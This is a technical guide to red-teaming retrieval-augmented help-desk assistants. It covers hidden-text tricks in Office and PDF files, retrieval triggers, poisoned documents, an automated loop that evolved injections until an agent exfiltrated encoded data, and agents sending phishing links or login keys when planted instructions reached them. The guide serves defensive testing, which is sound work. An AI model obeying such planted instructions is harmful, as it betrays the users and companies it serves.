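Published comparisons of these tools need checking. AI Exchange's September 2024 reviews list tests for indirect prompt injection under Promptfoo but not under PyRIT or garak, which both now document such tests. The October 2026 comparison by *raginject*'s developers is mostly accurate, but it lists planting documents in a real store as "not built in" to PyRIT. PyRIT's own example uploads a document to a running application and then queries it, though it doesn't remove the document afterward.

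Confidentiality is the first of two practical problems that affect the choice. According to Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning*, the command that generates poisoned documents sends the full text of the originals to a remote service and has no local alternative. Testers should use invented documents with it, or get the company's consent first.

Automatic verdicts can also be wrong. A tool that searches for a marker cannot distinguish a model that obeyed an instruction from one that refused and quoted it. In a trial by *raginject*'s developers, this error lowered one model's score by 8 points out of 100 and did not affect two others. A model that gives longer answers can look less secure, so someone has to read the answers behind the reported successful attacks or have a second model judge them.

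Testers also have to check the programs around the model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT does not itself run tools or verify that the surrounding system enforces its rules. AI Exchange recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the program that executes them. At the help desk, a tester could give the sending program a request with an outside recipient, without going through the model. If the program accepts the request, the control is missing.

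### SpecterOps's automated search for working injections

Most of these tools can run a saved list of attacks, but a skilled attacker revises a text until it works. *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (Guy, 2026), from the security company SpecterOps, shows how much of that revision a machine can do. Guy built a chat agent on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and gave it tools to search a Notion knowledge base, run system commands and make web requests. Guy then planted instructions in one Notion page and asked the agent the same question about that page each time. The instructions were meant to make the agent run a harmless command, encode its answer and send both to a server on Guy's machine.

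Testing each variant by hand took two to three minutes. The same text might work once and then fail repeatedly, so Guy could not tell whether a failure came from a defence, bad wording or the model's randomness. Guy then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build and run a loop that planted a text, questioned the target, logged the result, removed the text and used each batch of results to write the next batch of texts. The public version of the model that wrote the injections refused too often, so Guy switched to a less restricted version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI offers for security work.

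The loop advanced through six stages, from repeating a marker word to the complete attack. In one run of a later version, which left out the command, the loop made 440 attempts in 11 batches over two to three hours. The marker word appeared in 32 of the first 40 attempts. Getting the agent to make a web request was much harder and took six of the 11 batches. Once the loop had texts that did this, the final stage, which sent out encoded data, succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts.

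The texts that worked on Sonnet 4.5 failed on Sonnet 4.6, which warned the user about them. Guy restarted the search, and after several rounds of small changes found one text that worked in 90 percent of runs and another that worked in all of them. Guy does not say how many runs these rates are based on.

A person still had to set the goal and define success, and the definition was too loose at the command stage. The loop counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained the username the command should return, and the generator produced a text that simply printed the username. Guy had to write a stricter check, and also monitored the logs because the generator sometimes produced near-identical variants. Guy thinks someone with more experience of prompt injection might have found a working text faster by hand.

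The experiment provides little evidence about retrieval, since the question told the agent to search Notion and the planted page was about exactly that subject. The agent could also run system commands, which the help desk's assistant cannot. Testers of other pipelines should still try the same content in different formats, because a text that worked when Guy split it across several Notion blocks failed consistently as a single block.

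A company that stops testing after a perfect score on a fixed list of attacks won't know what a few hundred revised attempts might achieve. When *raginject*'s developers gave Sonnet 4.5 their 52 standard attacks directly in the prompt, the model resisted 81 percent of them, and all of them once they added a defensive system prompt. This doesn't contradict Guy's results, because Guy's agent had no such prompt.

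### What OWASP's guides ask for

OWASP has several overlapping guides, so a company that orders a test "according to OWASP" should specify which one. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide is the broadest. In its announcement, OWASP describes a risk-based method that covers toxic and biased output as well as prompt injection, data exposure and API misuse. The method calls for specialists in data science, security, ethics and law, and for continued monitoring after the test. Testers choose the threats that matter most to the system, such as prompt injection for a public chatbot or data leakage for a company with valuable secrets.

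AI Exchange covers only security and goes into much more detail on RAG. It divides the penetration test into five layers: ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output. It calls for people who understand search engineering as well as attacks, on the grounds that testers who only write prompts will miss the many RAG failures that come from the pipeline and its configuration. For RAG tests, it also refers readers to a third document, the OWASP AI Testing Guide.

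AI Exchange's general procedure for prompt injection allows a special test interface, as long as the attack text passes through the same filters and insertion steps as real untrusted data. Its RAG procedure is stricter and requires testers to put a document through the real ingestion pipeline. The stricter procedure is better for the help desk because a special interface might leave out the mailbox.

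AI Exchange also has a rule for deciding whether a system has failed. Testers consider both the harm an attack caused and the likelihood that someone will attempt it, assuming that attackers already know the technique. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends mainly on whether an attacker can get text into the system unnoticed. Because the help desk has an open mailbox, its testers could hardly rate that as unlikely. If the attack works but raises an alarm, the company may accept the risk, provided its staff can respond before the harm is done.

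## Ingestion: what the parser passes on that a reviewer does not see

Suppose a support agent opens an emailed attachment, sees an ordinary price list and saves it to the ticket archive. The agent has seen the page as Word or a PDF viewer rendered it, but the parser usually extracts text directly from the file's internal structure. The index can therefore contain words the agent never saw, or lack words that were on the page, so the agent's approval is weak evidence of what the pipeline will pass to the model.

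Developers accept this difference largely because of cost. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) estimates that extracting text from an Office document is roughly a hundred times cheaper than turning its pages into images for a model to read.

### How the page and the text come apart

Ordinary formatting is enough to hide text. An author can put white letters on a white page, shrink them to almost nothing or place them beyond the page's edge. Word has a setting for hidden text, Excel can hide rows and whole sheets, and a web page can contain paragraphs that the browser never displays. Many parsers keep the text but discard the formatting, so hidden sentences look the same as visible ones in the parser's output.

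Text also sits in parts of a file that few readers open, such as speaker notes, comments, document properties and image descriptions for screen readers. Most of it has legitimate uses. In a sample of real files, Li found speaker notes in 71 percent of 312 presentations and hidden text in 7 percent of 1,000 Word documents. A filter that rejected every file with unseen text would block most presentations.

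Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width and letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". If an attacker puts one of these in a word, a person still reads the word normally, but a filter searching for it fails to match it. Unicode's marks for right-to-left scripts also let an attacker display text in a different order from the file.

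A PDF stores the shape of each letter separately from the character it stands for, which lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts. The PDF standard does not require the two to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes a page that displays "SAFE" while some parsers extract "FRAUD". *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues) uses a similar font trick on web pages. Many scanned PDFs also have an invisible layer of recognised text behind the page image. Anyone who can edit the file can change that text without altering the image.

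Some of these differences involve no hidden text. An Excel cell may hold 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because accountants often show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors Li tested passed on the stored 1,000,000. On slides, the author can place text boxes anywhere, and the file format defines no reading order. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors Li tested returned a test slide's text boxes in the wrong order. Li used this behaviour to build a slide on which a contractor promises to compensate a client, but in the extracted text the client compensates the contractor.

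Parsers also lose visible text. In Li's tests, two common Word extractors, python-docx and unstructured, each dropped six kinds, including headers, footers and footnotes. If the footer of a Word file limits a procedure to test accounts, the help desk assistant may recommend the procedure to everyone, even with no attacker involved.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Li's method for finding these differences suits a penetration test because it doesn't require access to the parser's code. Li put a unique marker in each place where an Office file can hold text, ran ten widely used extractors on the files and searched the output for the markers. Every extractor failed in at least one place. In 19 places, at least one extractor picked up text that a reader can't see in the normal view, and in another 12, at least one dropped text that a reader can see.

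A tester could adapt this for the help desk:

1. Build a test file for each format that the mailbox accepts, with a different marker in the body, the footer, the notes, the image description and every other place to be tested.
2. Open each file in the program that employees use, save a picture of every page and note which markers are visible.
3. Email the files to the help desk and read the chunks that the pipeline makes from them.
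4. Compare the pictures with the chunks, marker by marker, and then check the order of the text and the values of the numbers.

The marker in the body is a control, like account A in the two-account test. The last check matters because a search for markers would not reveal that every figure in a spreadsheet is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Liu and Ming compared displayed PDF pages with their extracted text, using ten programs that can both display and extract. They screened the page images with character recognition, then inspected every image by hand. They confirmed 25 ways to make page and text differ, and tried them on 16 PDF tools in all. Each worked on at least one tool. Adobe Acrobat was the least affected, with 9 of the 25, and PDFium, the open-source PDF engine in Chrome, was the most affected, with 22. A tester therefore learns little from testing a parser other than the one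 the company runs.

The markers can also help when a supplier keeps its parser secret. Each parser returns a characteristic pattern of hits and misses, and Liu and Ming could use these patterns to identify the likely parser, at least among the tools they had already measured.

A company can avoid most of these gaps by having software read an image of each page instead of extracting its text. But Liu and Ming found a commercial web chat service where hidden content reached the model from longer PDFs but not from short ones, possibly because the service switches to text extraction for long files. A tester should send the help desk both a one-page attachment and a long one.

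### What the data-loader study measured

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested this stage on a larger scale. They automated 19 attack techniques for Word, HTML and PDF files and ran them against five popular data loaders, the components that open a file and return its text. Some inject text that a reader can't see, and others obfuscate visible text so that the loader returns it damaged. The attacks succeeded in 74.4 percent of 357 scenarios.

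A loader outputs only text, so success at this stage means only that hidden words came through or that visible words came out garbled or missing. No language model has read or acted on the text yet. The 74.4 percent is also an average over scenarios the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how often a criminal's attachment would get through.

Castagnaro and colleagues then tried the attacks on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and also reported high success rates. This experiment is better evidence than the first that hidden text can change answers, although the commercial services may have changed since July 2025.

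The average probably hides large differences between techniques. *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a second-hand summary from the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that manipulated fonts and look-alike letters succeeded every time, while text in metadata mostly failed. OwnYourAI sells security assessments of RAG systems, and its account is best used as a hint about which techniques to test first.

The researchers' free toolkit won't reproduce the whole study. Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit* lists zero-size and transparent text among the working injection methods but marks metadata, text outside the page and text in the background colour as unfinished. It lists only altered characters among the things its scanner can detect, so a clean scan does not rule out a hidden paragraph in white text.

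Newer results show that the effect on answers varies between products. In October 2026, Li gave four chat assistants a compliance report with a false security certification in hidden text, and asked each for a summary ten times. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot repeated the false claim without comment in all ten trials, while ChatGPT did so in none. Li could not tell whether ChatGPT's parser dropped the text or the model ignored it. However, the spreadsheet with the thousandfold error misled ChatGPT in all ten trials. The assistants received the files directly from the user, so the trials did not involve retrieval from a corpus.

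### How much cleaning the text helps

The obvious remedy for hidden text is to clean each document before indexing it. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well this works, with defences that a tester can switch on and off. Its corpus has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, and each page with a planted instruction has a harmless counterpart. The pipeline uses overlapping chunks and a default top-K of five. An attack counts as successful only if the model follows the planted instruction, which is a much stricter standard than getting text through a loader.

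Sanitising removes or neutralises hidden and off-screen parts of a page, along with risky attributes. Unicode normalisation converts variant forms of a character to a standard one, and Guo and Wei's version also strips invisible characters. Their third defence requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for each sentence of its answer, and regenerates any sentence without a citation. In every configuration, they also prompted the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

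| Where the instruction sat | No cleaning | Sanitising | Normalisation | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
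| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning worked against the tricks it was designed for and did almost nothing against the rest. Sanitising cut the average by nearly half but did not remove zero-width characters. Normalisation cut it by only a seventh, because four of the five rows contain no unusual characters for it to remove. A reviewer who finds "input sanitisation: on" in the help desk's settings should ask which of these rows it covers.

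The effect of the citation rule is harder to isolate because the main comparison doesn't test it alone. As a rough estimate, if sanitising and normalisation together did as well in each row as the better of the two did separately, the average would be about 10 percent. With all three defences it was 4.7 percent, so the citation rule probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

Guo and Wei used models from before 2025, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so their percentages are out of date. The differences between rows should hold for longer, because they depend mostly on what the cleaning programs remove. Sanitising added only about 3 percent to the typical response time, and sanitising and normalisation together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points.

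A tester should still check look-alike letters separately. NFKC, the normalisation standard Guo and Wei used, turns a full-width Latin "a" into an ordinary one but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode defines it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one.

### Whole or in pieces

The parser's output then goes through chunking, which can accidentally spoil an attack. For example, a 300-word email to the help desk might contain a planted passage from word 181 to word 240. The first 20 words of the passage describe a problem with rejected passwords, and the other 40 give a false telephone number for the IT department. The pipeline cuts the email into fixed-size chunks that don't overlap.

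| Chunk size | Where the passage goes | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 20 words in chunk 2 and 40 in chunk 3 | The false number is in a chunk that no longer mentions passwords, so a question about passwords may not retrieve it |
| 150 words | All 60 words in chunk 2 | The number and the problem stay together and make up 40 percent of the chunk |

The smaller chunk size isn't a reliable security control, and nobody chose it as one. If the attacker had written 20 more words of introduction, the passage would have started at word 201 and fitted into chunk 3.

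For a passage of L words that starts at a random point, with chunks of S words and L no greater than S, the probability of a split is

(L − 1) / S.

A 60-word planted passage has a 59 percent chance of being split across 100-word chunks and a 39 percent chance with 150-word chunks. Many pipelines overlap neighbouring chunks to avoid cutting useful sentences in half. The overlap also protects planted text, because any passage no longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one chunk.

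Chunk size made little difference in Guo and Wei's tests, possibly because the chunks overlapped. The success rate varied by at most 2.2 percentage points across chunks of 256, 512 and 768 tokens. Neighbouring chunks shared 128 tokens, or about 100 words, so an instruction shorter than that would have stayed whole in at least one chunk at all three sizes.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on attacks that plant a false answer. They argue that earlier researchers often tested with documents too short to need splitting and with questions worded exactly as the attacker expected. Hu and colleagues used longer documents and split them into chunks of 128 tokens, the size that had given the most accurate answers before any attack. In that setup, AuthChain, the best of the four earlier methods they tried, got Llama 3 8B (2024) to give the attacker's chosen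 answer to 54 percent of questions about the Harry Potter books.

AuthChain's passages averaged about 115 words, or about 143 tokens at the ratio Hu and colleagues give, so a typical passage could not fit in one chunk. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier methods' success by another 40 to 50 percent.

Hu and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions. They trained a small language model to write planted passages, and rewarded it when a simulated RAG system retrieved the passage and gave the false answer. They cut each passage at a random point and scored the more effective piece, so the model learned to write text that works even after a split. They also rewarded passages that still worked when the question was reworded.

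The resulting passages averaged 31 words and succeeded for 88 percent of the same questions. Rewording the questions lowered the rate by only 7 percent. When Hu and colleagues left out the training for pipeline conditions, success fell to 59 percent, although the search still retrieved 91 percent of the passages. Much of the loss therefore came after retrieval, perhaps because the retrieved piece no longer contained enough of the false answer.

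If a tester uses a saved list of published attacks and the help desk's pipeline happens to cut most of them in two, the report will show a low success rate, and the company may credit its filters. Hu and colleagues warn of this false reassurance. A tester can guard against it by reading the stored chunks to see whether each planted passage is whole, and by planting the same passage at several positions in a document. If the passage fails only where a chunk boundary cuts it, the protection is accidental, and a change in chunk size could remove it.

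The 88 percent figure also needs some caution. Hu and colleagues designed the attack, ran the comparison and trained the passage writer on the questions they were attacking. On news questions outside the training set, its success rate dropped from 83 to 74 percent, still ahead of the earlier methods. Newer models gave no obvious protection, since success stayed between 86 and 92 percent across a range that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. But success here means a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often a planted instruction would make the help desk's assistant send a message.

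### Text that looks like what it is

Sanitising can remove a sentence because a reader couldn't see it, but that gives it no reason to remove a false sentence in plain black type. Guo and Wei found that 49 percent of the attacks that still worked after their defences were visible instructions in the body of the page. Requiring citations cut success in that group by 78 percent, which makes sense because an instruction is rarely useful as evidence for an answer. A false fact, however, can serve as evidence. If a support ticket gives the wrong telephone number for the IT department, the model can quote it accurately and cite the ticket.

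Attackers can also revise visible text until it gets past the defences. In Guo and Wei's tests on 2,350 real web pages, rewriting the attacks raised their success rate from 12.0 to 15.8 percent against sanitising, and from 4.3 to 5.4 percent against all three defences. The rewrites were not aimed at the exact prompt in use, so an attacker who knew that prompt might do better.

Checks for unnatural writing offer limited help. One common check measures perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict, because machine-made attack text is often a jumble of words. The passages from Hu and colleagues' generator had an average perplexity of 13, against 23 for the Harry Potter dataset as a whole, so a filter looking for high values would be more likely to flag the genuine text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes attackers who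 paraphrase planted text until its statistics are close to those of normal writing. A human editor might still notice the repetition in one of Hu and colleagues' published examples, which makes the same claim in three consecutive sentences.

Many earlier attacks copied the expected question into the planted document to improve its ranking, which is another telltale sign and makes the document easy to filter. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes the false material with harmless text on the subject, and reports strong average success against seven defences designed for RAG.

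Paraphrasing every retrieved chunk still leaves the false claim in place, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning, which this attack relies on. When Hu and colleagues had a model paraphrase the chunks before Llama 3 8B answered, their attack's success rate fell from 88 to 76 percent. To guard against a false telephone number, the help desk has to rely on the rule in its test plan that the assistant takes contact details only from the intranet.

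## Retrieval: whether planted text reaches the model

A planted email that survives parsing and chunking has no effect until a search of the help desk's index returns it. The assistant receives only five chunks for each question, and whether one of them comes from the email depends as much on the question and the rest of the corpus as on the email itself.

### The retrieval condition

Many vector databases rank chunks by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For a question with embedding q and a chunk with embedding d, it is

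sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

where |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

Let s_K be the similarity of the K-th best clean chunk, counting only chunks that nobody planted. A single planted chunk p gets into the top-K only if

sim(q, p) > s_K.

With K = 5, the planted chunk doesn't have to beat the best chunk in the corpus. It only has to beat the fifth-best.

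Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an employee asks why the remote-access software rejects her new password. Her question's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5. The six best clean chunks score 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78, so a planted chunk has to score more than 0.80 to rank in the top five. The testers have planted two short canary documents.

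| Canary document | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about a new printer | (5, 0) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 | Falls short |
| Email about passwords rejected after a change | (12, 5) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 | Ranks third |

The second canary also pushes out the clean chunk that scored 0.80, so the model receives one fewer piece of genuine evidence.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions a planted passage must meet to change an answer. The system must first retrieve the passage (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The simpler of the paper's two methods needs no access to the embedding model. It puts the expected question in front of the false passage to raise its similarity to that question.

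*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated this attack in the original setup, with an older embedding model, Contriever, and one planted passage per question. The language model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, so the success rates are out of date.

| Question set | False passage alone: retrieved | False passage alone: attack succeeded | Question in front: retrieved | Question in front: attack succeeded |
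|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56% | 31% | 99% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 46% | 32% | 97% | 61% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 66% | 100% | 64% |

Even without the question placed in front of the false passage, the search returned it about half the time or more. A false answer is about the same subject as the question, so the two are already fairly similar. The false telephone number in the help desk's test plan has the same advantage if the ticket describes a password problem.

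### Instructions with and without a trigger

A planted instruction usually ranks lower, because an order to ignore other documents has little in common with a question about passwords. Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one text telling the model to disregard everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether it came in the top five results. On its own, the text never reached the top five in any collection.

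The attack splits the planted text into two parts. The attack fragment contains the instruction. The trigger fragment, a short string of tokens placed before it, serves only to raise the text's similarity to a chosen question. A program finds the trigger by trial and error, scoring many candidate strings with the embedding model and gradually favouring tokens from the highest-scoring ones. The attacker needs access to the embedding model's output, which anyone can buy, but not to its internal workings or the contents of the corpus.

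| Collection | Trigger of 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

According to the paper's summary, retrieval was nearly 100 percent across the benchmarks. With ten-token triggers, that is roughly true of eight collections, but not of the last three named in the table. Triggers of about 15 tokens typically raised the rate on the harder collections above 80 percent. Copying the question in front of the instruction worked much less well, reaching only about 20 percent on ArguAna.

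A trigger cost about $0.21 per question with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. At the lower price, an attacker could prepare texts for the help desk's 100 most common questions for about $21. The attacker would have to guess those questions, but outsiders can usually find out which remote-access software a company uses and what commonly goes wrong with it.

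Chang and colleagues also prove that finding a trigger guaranteed to beat a given threshold can be computationally intractable (NP-hard), even for very simple embeddings. Their program therefore looks for a nearly optimal trigger, and they prove that it finds one with high probability if each token contributes to the similarity independently. Real embedding models meet this condition only roughly, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

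The split often lets testers reuse one part with a different version of the other. A trigger built for one attack fragment also raised the similarity of other fragments, from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. Testers could keep a working trigger and try several harmless instructions behind it, checking the rank each time. If a chunk boundary separates the two parts, the instruction loses its trigger.

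### Competition from clean chunks

Collection size had no visible effect on the attack. The attack met almost no resistance on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, while ArguAna, with 87,000, was among the hardest collections to attack. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to corpus competition, their term for the similarity between a question and its K-th best clean chunk, which is the threshold s_K from the retrieval condition.

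In NFCorpus, where the attack always succeeded, the average threshold was about 0.64. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. These are averages over groups of questions, so they don't separate the effect of competition from that of other differences between the collections, but the retrieval condition gives good reason to expect this pattern.

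For the help desk, a question about an ordinary password reset is probably hard to hijack because dozens of pages and tickets answer it well. A question about an error message that first appeared last week is easier to hijack because the fifth-best clean chunk may be barely relevant. An attacker who reads the software supplier's public fault reports could write an email about the new error before the company has written a page about it.

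Testers can find these weak points before they plant anything. They could run 200 questions from old tickets through the search and record the fifth-best similarity for each, then focus on the questions with the lowest values. These values can't be compared across embedding models. Testing only well-documented questions will make the pipeline look safer than it is. Testing on a small copy will make it look less safe, because planted text has fewer documents to compete with and the fifth-best similarity is lower.

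### When the attacker does not know the embedding model

A larger or newer embedding model gave little protection against a trigger built for it. Chang and colleagues tried eight models, from 110 million to 8 billion parameters, on a collection of financial questions and report nearly perfect retrieval throughout. (Another experiment in the same paper gives 80 percent for OpenAI's model, which is high but hardly perfect.)

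The attack was less reliable when the attacker built the trigger on a different embedding model from the target's. Triggers built on the smallest Qwen3 embedding model put only 10 percent of the planted texts in the top five when the target used OpenAI's model. Triggers built on OpenAI's model put an average of 74 percent there when the target used other models. Triggers built on one model generally worked on others in the same family. Keeping the name of the embedding model secret may help the company, but there are few popular models, and an attacker can send several emails with triggers built on different ones.

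The position of the trigger can also matter. On most models, retrieval stayed above 50 percent when the trigger was moved away from the start of the text. On OpenAI's model, a trigger that worked at the start failed almost completely when moved 20 tokens in. A pipeline that puts the sender's name and the subject line before each chunk could therefore block such an attack by accident. But a trigger prepared for the end of the text still worked 60 percent of the time on that model, so an attacker who expected the added text could allow for it.

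### When the attacker does not know the question

Chang and colleagues prepared each trigger for a particular question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack first described in December 2025, assumes that the attacker knows neither the questions nor the models and can plant only one document.

The attacker starts with a genuine document and chooses a fact in it to falsify. A language model writes questions about that fact from the viewpoint of six kinds of reader, including a novice, a critic and an expert. It then rewrites the document around the false claim and works the questions into the prose. Finally, a program scores each draft with a stand-in search model and a stand-in language model, and prompts revisions until the score stops improving. The finished text is readable and contains no jumbled trigger.

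Chen and colleagues tested the planted documents with real questions that they had not used to prepare them. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, using a 2025 embedding model (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) and K = 5. The planted document reached the top five in 75.7 percent of trials on biomedical literature, 99.7 percent on financial reports and 100 percent on news events.

Chen and colleagues also varied K for the biomedical collection, which has about 40,100 documents, close to the size of the help desk's corpus. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, wrote the answers.

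| K | Planted document retrieved | False answer, when retrieved | False answer, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

Their published success rates count only the trials in which the search returned the planted document, so the last column is the product of the two before it. By that measure, the choice of K made almost no difference. A larger K made the planted document more likely to be retrieved but also gave the model more genuine evidence, and the two effects cancelled out. Raising K to dilute planted text may therefore gain a company nothing.

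The attack was much weaker when it used one document to falsify answers about many facts. The document still reached the top five results in 40 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the collection, but it produced false answers in only 16 to 19 percent of all trials.

"Not knowing the question" also means only that the attacker doesn't know the employee's wording. The attacker still has the document that answers the question and knows which fact to target. An outsider who writes to the help desk can't read the intranet, but the software supplier's public help pages may cover the same problem.

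Readable text seems to transfer better between embedding models than a jumble of tokens. Documents that Chen and colleagues prepared with OpenAI's larger embedding model reached the top five in 75.1 percent of trials on a model from another developer. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent in Chang and colleagues' worst case, because the two studies used different collections and questions. Still, the results suggest that testers should try both kinds of text.

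### Obstacles between the search and the prompt

One possible defence is to paraphrase each question before searching, so that it no longer matches the wording an attacker prepared for. When Chang and colleagues tried this, retrieval of the planted text stayed above 90 percent on eight of the 11 collections, but fell to about 44 percent on TREC-COVID and 68 percent on MS MARCO. They then prepared triggers against several paraphrases, and the rate on MS MARCO rose to 79 percent, higher than before the defence. Paraphrasing lowered retrieval of Chen and colleagues' readable documents only from 75.7 to 74.3 percent.

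Chang and colleagues tested two other defences. The first was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how hard text is for a language model to predict. Planted texts averaged 154 and clean documents 47, but repeating the planted text within the same document lowered its average to 14, because repeated text is easy to predict. A filter that also rejected unusually low values might catch this, but they didn't try one. The second defence, replacing ten random tokens in each document with blanks, had no effect on retrieval. Blanking out exactly the trigger's tokens did reduce it, but a defender has no simple way to find them, because many are common words such as "business".

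All the retrieval rates so far come from pipelines that search by embedding alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that two common additions, hybrid search and reranking, could weaken their attack.

Hybrid search combines the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking. One common method gives each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. A planted text that ranks 1st by embedding but 400th by keyword gets 0.019 points. A clean chunk that ranks 8th and 6th gets 0.030, so it ranks higher. But a planted text that also repeats the question's words might rank 1st and 3rd, which gives it 0.032. Chang and colleagues' published example of a trigger reuses several words of its question. Hybrid search may therefore stop some odd token strings while helping planted text that is openly about the subject.

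A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and scores how well they fit. Because it is slower, a pipeline might apply it only to the 50 best chunks from the first search and keep five. Planted text then gets through the first search more easily, because it only has to beat the 50th-best clean chunk, but it must also reach the reranker's top five, which is harder. A reranker may well put a bare instruction near the bottom. It is much less likely to reject a ticket about rejected passwords that contains a false telephone number, because the ticket looks like a good answer. Rerankers can also be attacked directly. The trick of copying the question into the text comes from a 2022 attack on ranking models.

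Testers can measure a reranker's effect by logging each canary's rank before and after reranking. If a canary falls from 3rd to 30th, the reranker kept it out of the model's context, so the testers should repeat the test whenever the company replaces the reranker.

Metadata filters remove chunks from the search whatever their similarity to the query. If the help desk searches only the intranet for contact details, an emailed telephone number can't reach the prompt for that kind of question. A filter is therefore a much firmer obstacle than a ranking, but only if the pipeline recognises questions about contact details reliably and sets the source label from the route by which the text arrived, not from properties that the sender can edit. The filter won't help once a support agent has copied the email onto an intranet page.

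A test of the filter needs a control, because a canary may also be missing from the results if it ranked too low. The testers can plant the same text through the mailbox and on an intranet page, then ask the same question. If the search returns the intranet copy but not the emailed one, the filter is the likely reason. Calculating the emailed copy's similarity to the question would confirm that it was high enough for the search to return it.

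### Testing retrieval and the model separately

If the search never returns a canary, the test doesn't show whether the model would obey an instruction in it. Testers therefore need two tests. In a natural-retrieval test, they plant the text, ask the questions an employee would normally ask, and record whether the text reaches the prompt. In a forced-inclusion test, they put the text into the prompt themselves, in place of one of the five clean chunks, and record what the model does.

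Much of the earlier research on indirect prompt injection used setups in which the planted text was certain to be retrieved. Chang and colleagues point to studies in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email is the planted one, or in which the corpus contains only the malicious text.

Chang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on assistants that could search a real archive of company emails. They planted one email for each of ten questions and repeated every experiment five times. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. In the natural-retrieval runs below, the planted email had a ten-token trigger, and the search returned it every time.

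| Model and attacker's goal | Forced inclusion, no trigger | Natural retrieval, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: answer "Yes" | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o: send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini: copy the attack into outgoing email | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini: run the attacker's program | 4% | 26% |
| GPT-4o in a group of cooperating agents: run the attacker's program | 58% | 72% |

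The last row shows how often the program sent private login keys to the attacker. Adding the question to the trigger raised that rate to 80 percent, the paper's best-known result.

Even when the planted text was always retrieved, attacks succeeded between 2 and 92 percent of the time, so a high retrieval rate is a poor guide to harm. The model matters too. When Chang and colleagues gave the "Yes" instruction to 11 open models in a plain RAG pipeline, most of them, including Vicuna (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025), obeyed it nearly every time.

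The two columns also differ, and neither is consistently higher. Some of this is chance, because ten questions are a small sample and the 58 percent figure varied by about 18 points between repeats. But the difference between 4 and 26 percent is harder to attribute to chance. The forced-inclusion runs used the instruction without its trigger, and the trigger's added words may have changed how the model treated the email. Testers should therefore force in the exact chunk the index holds, including any trigger and any label the pipeline adds.

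For natural retrieval, testers should log the query the pipeline runs, because the assistants in these experiments often rewrote the user's question before searching. In one task with GPT-4o, this rewriting helped reduce retrieval to 56 percent for emails that merely copied the original question, while emails with a trigger were still retrieved every time.

| Natural retrieval | Forced inclusion | What the testers can conclude |
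|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Model obeys | The attack works up to this point, and only the programs around the model can still stop it |
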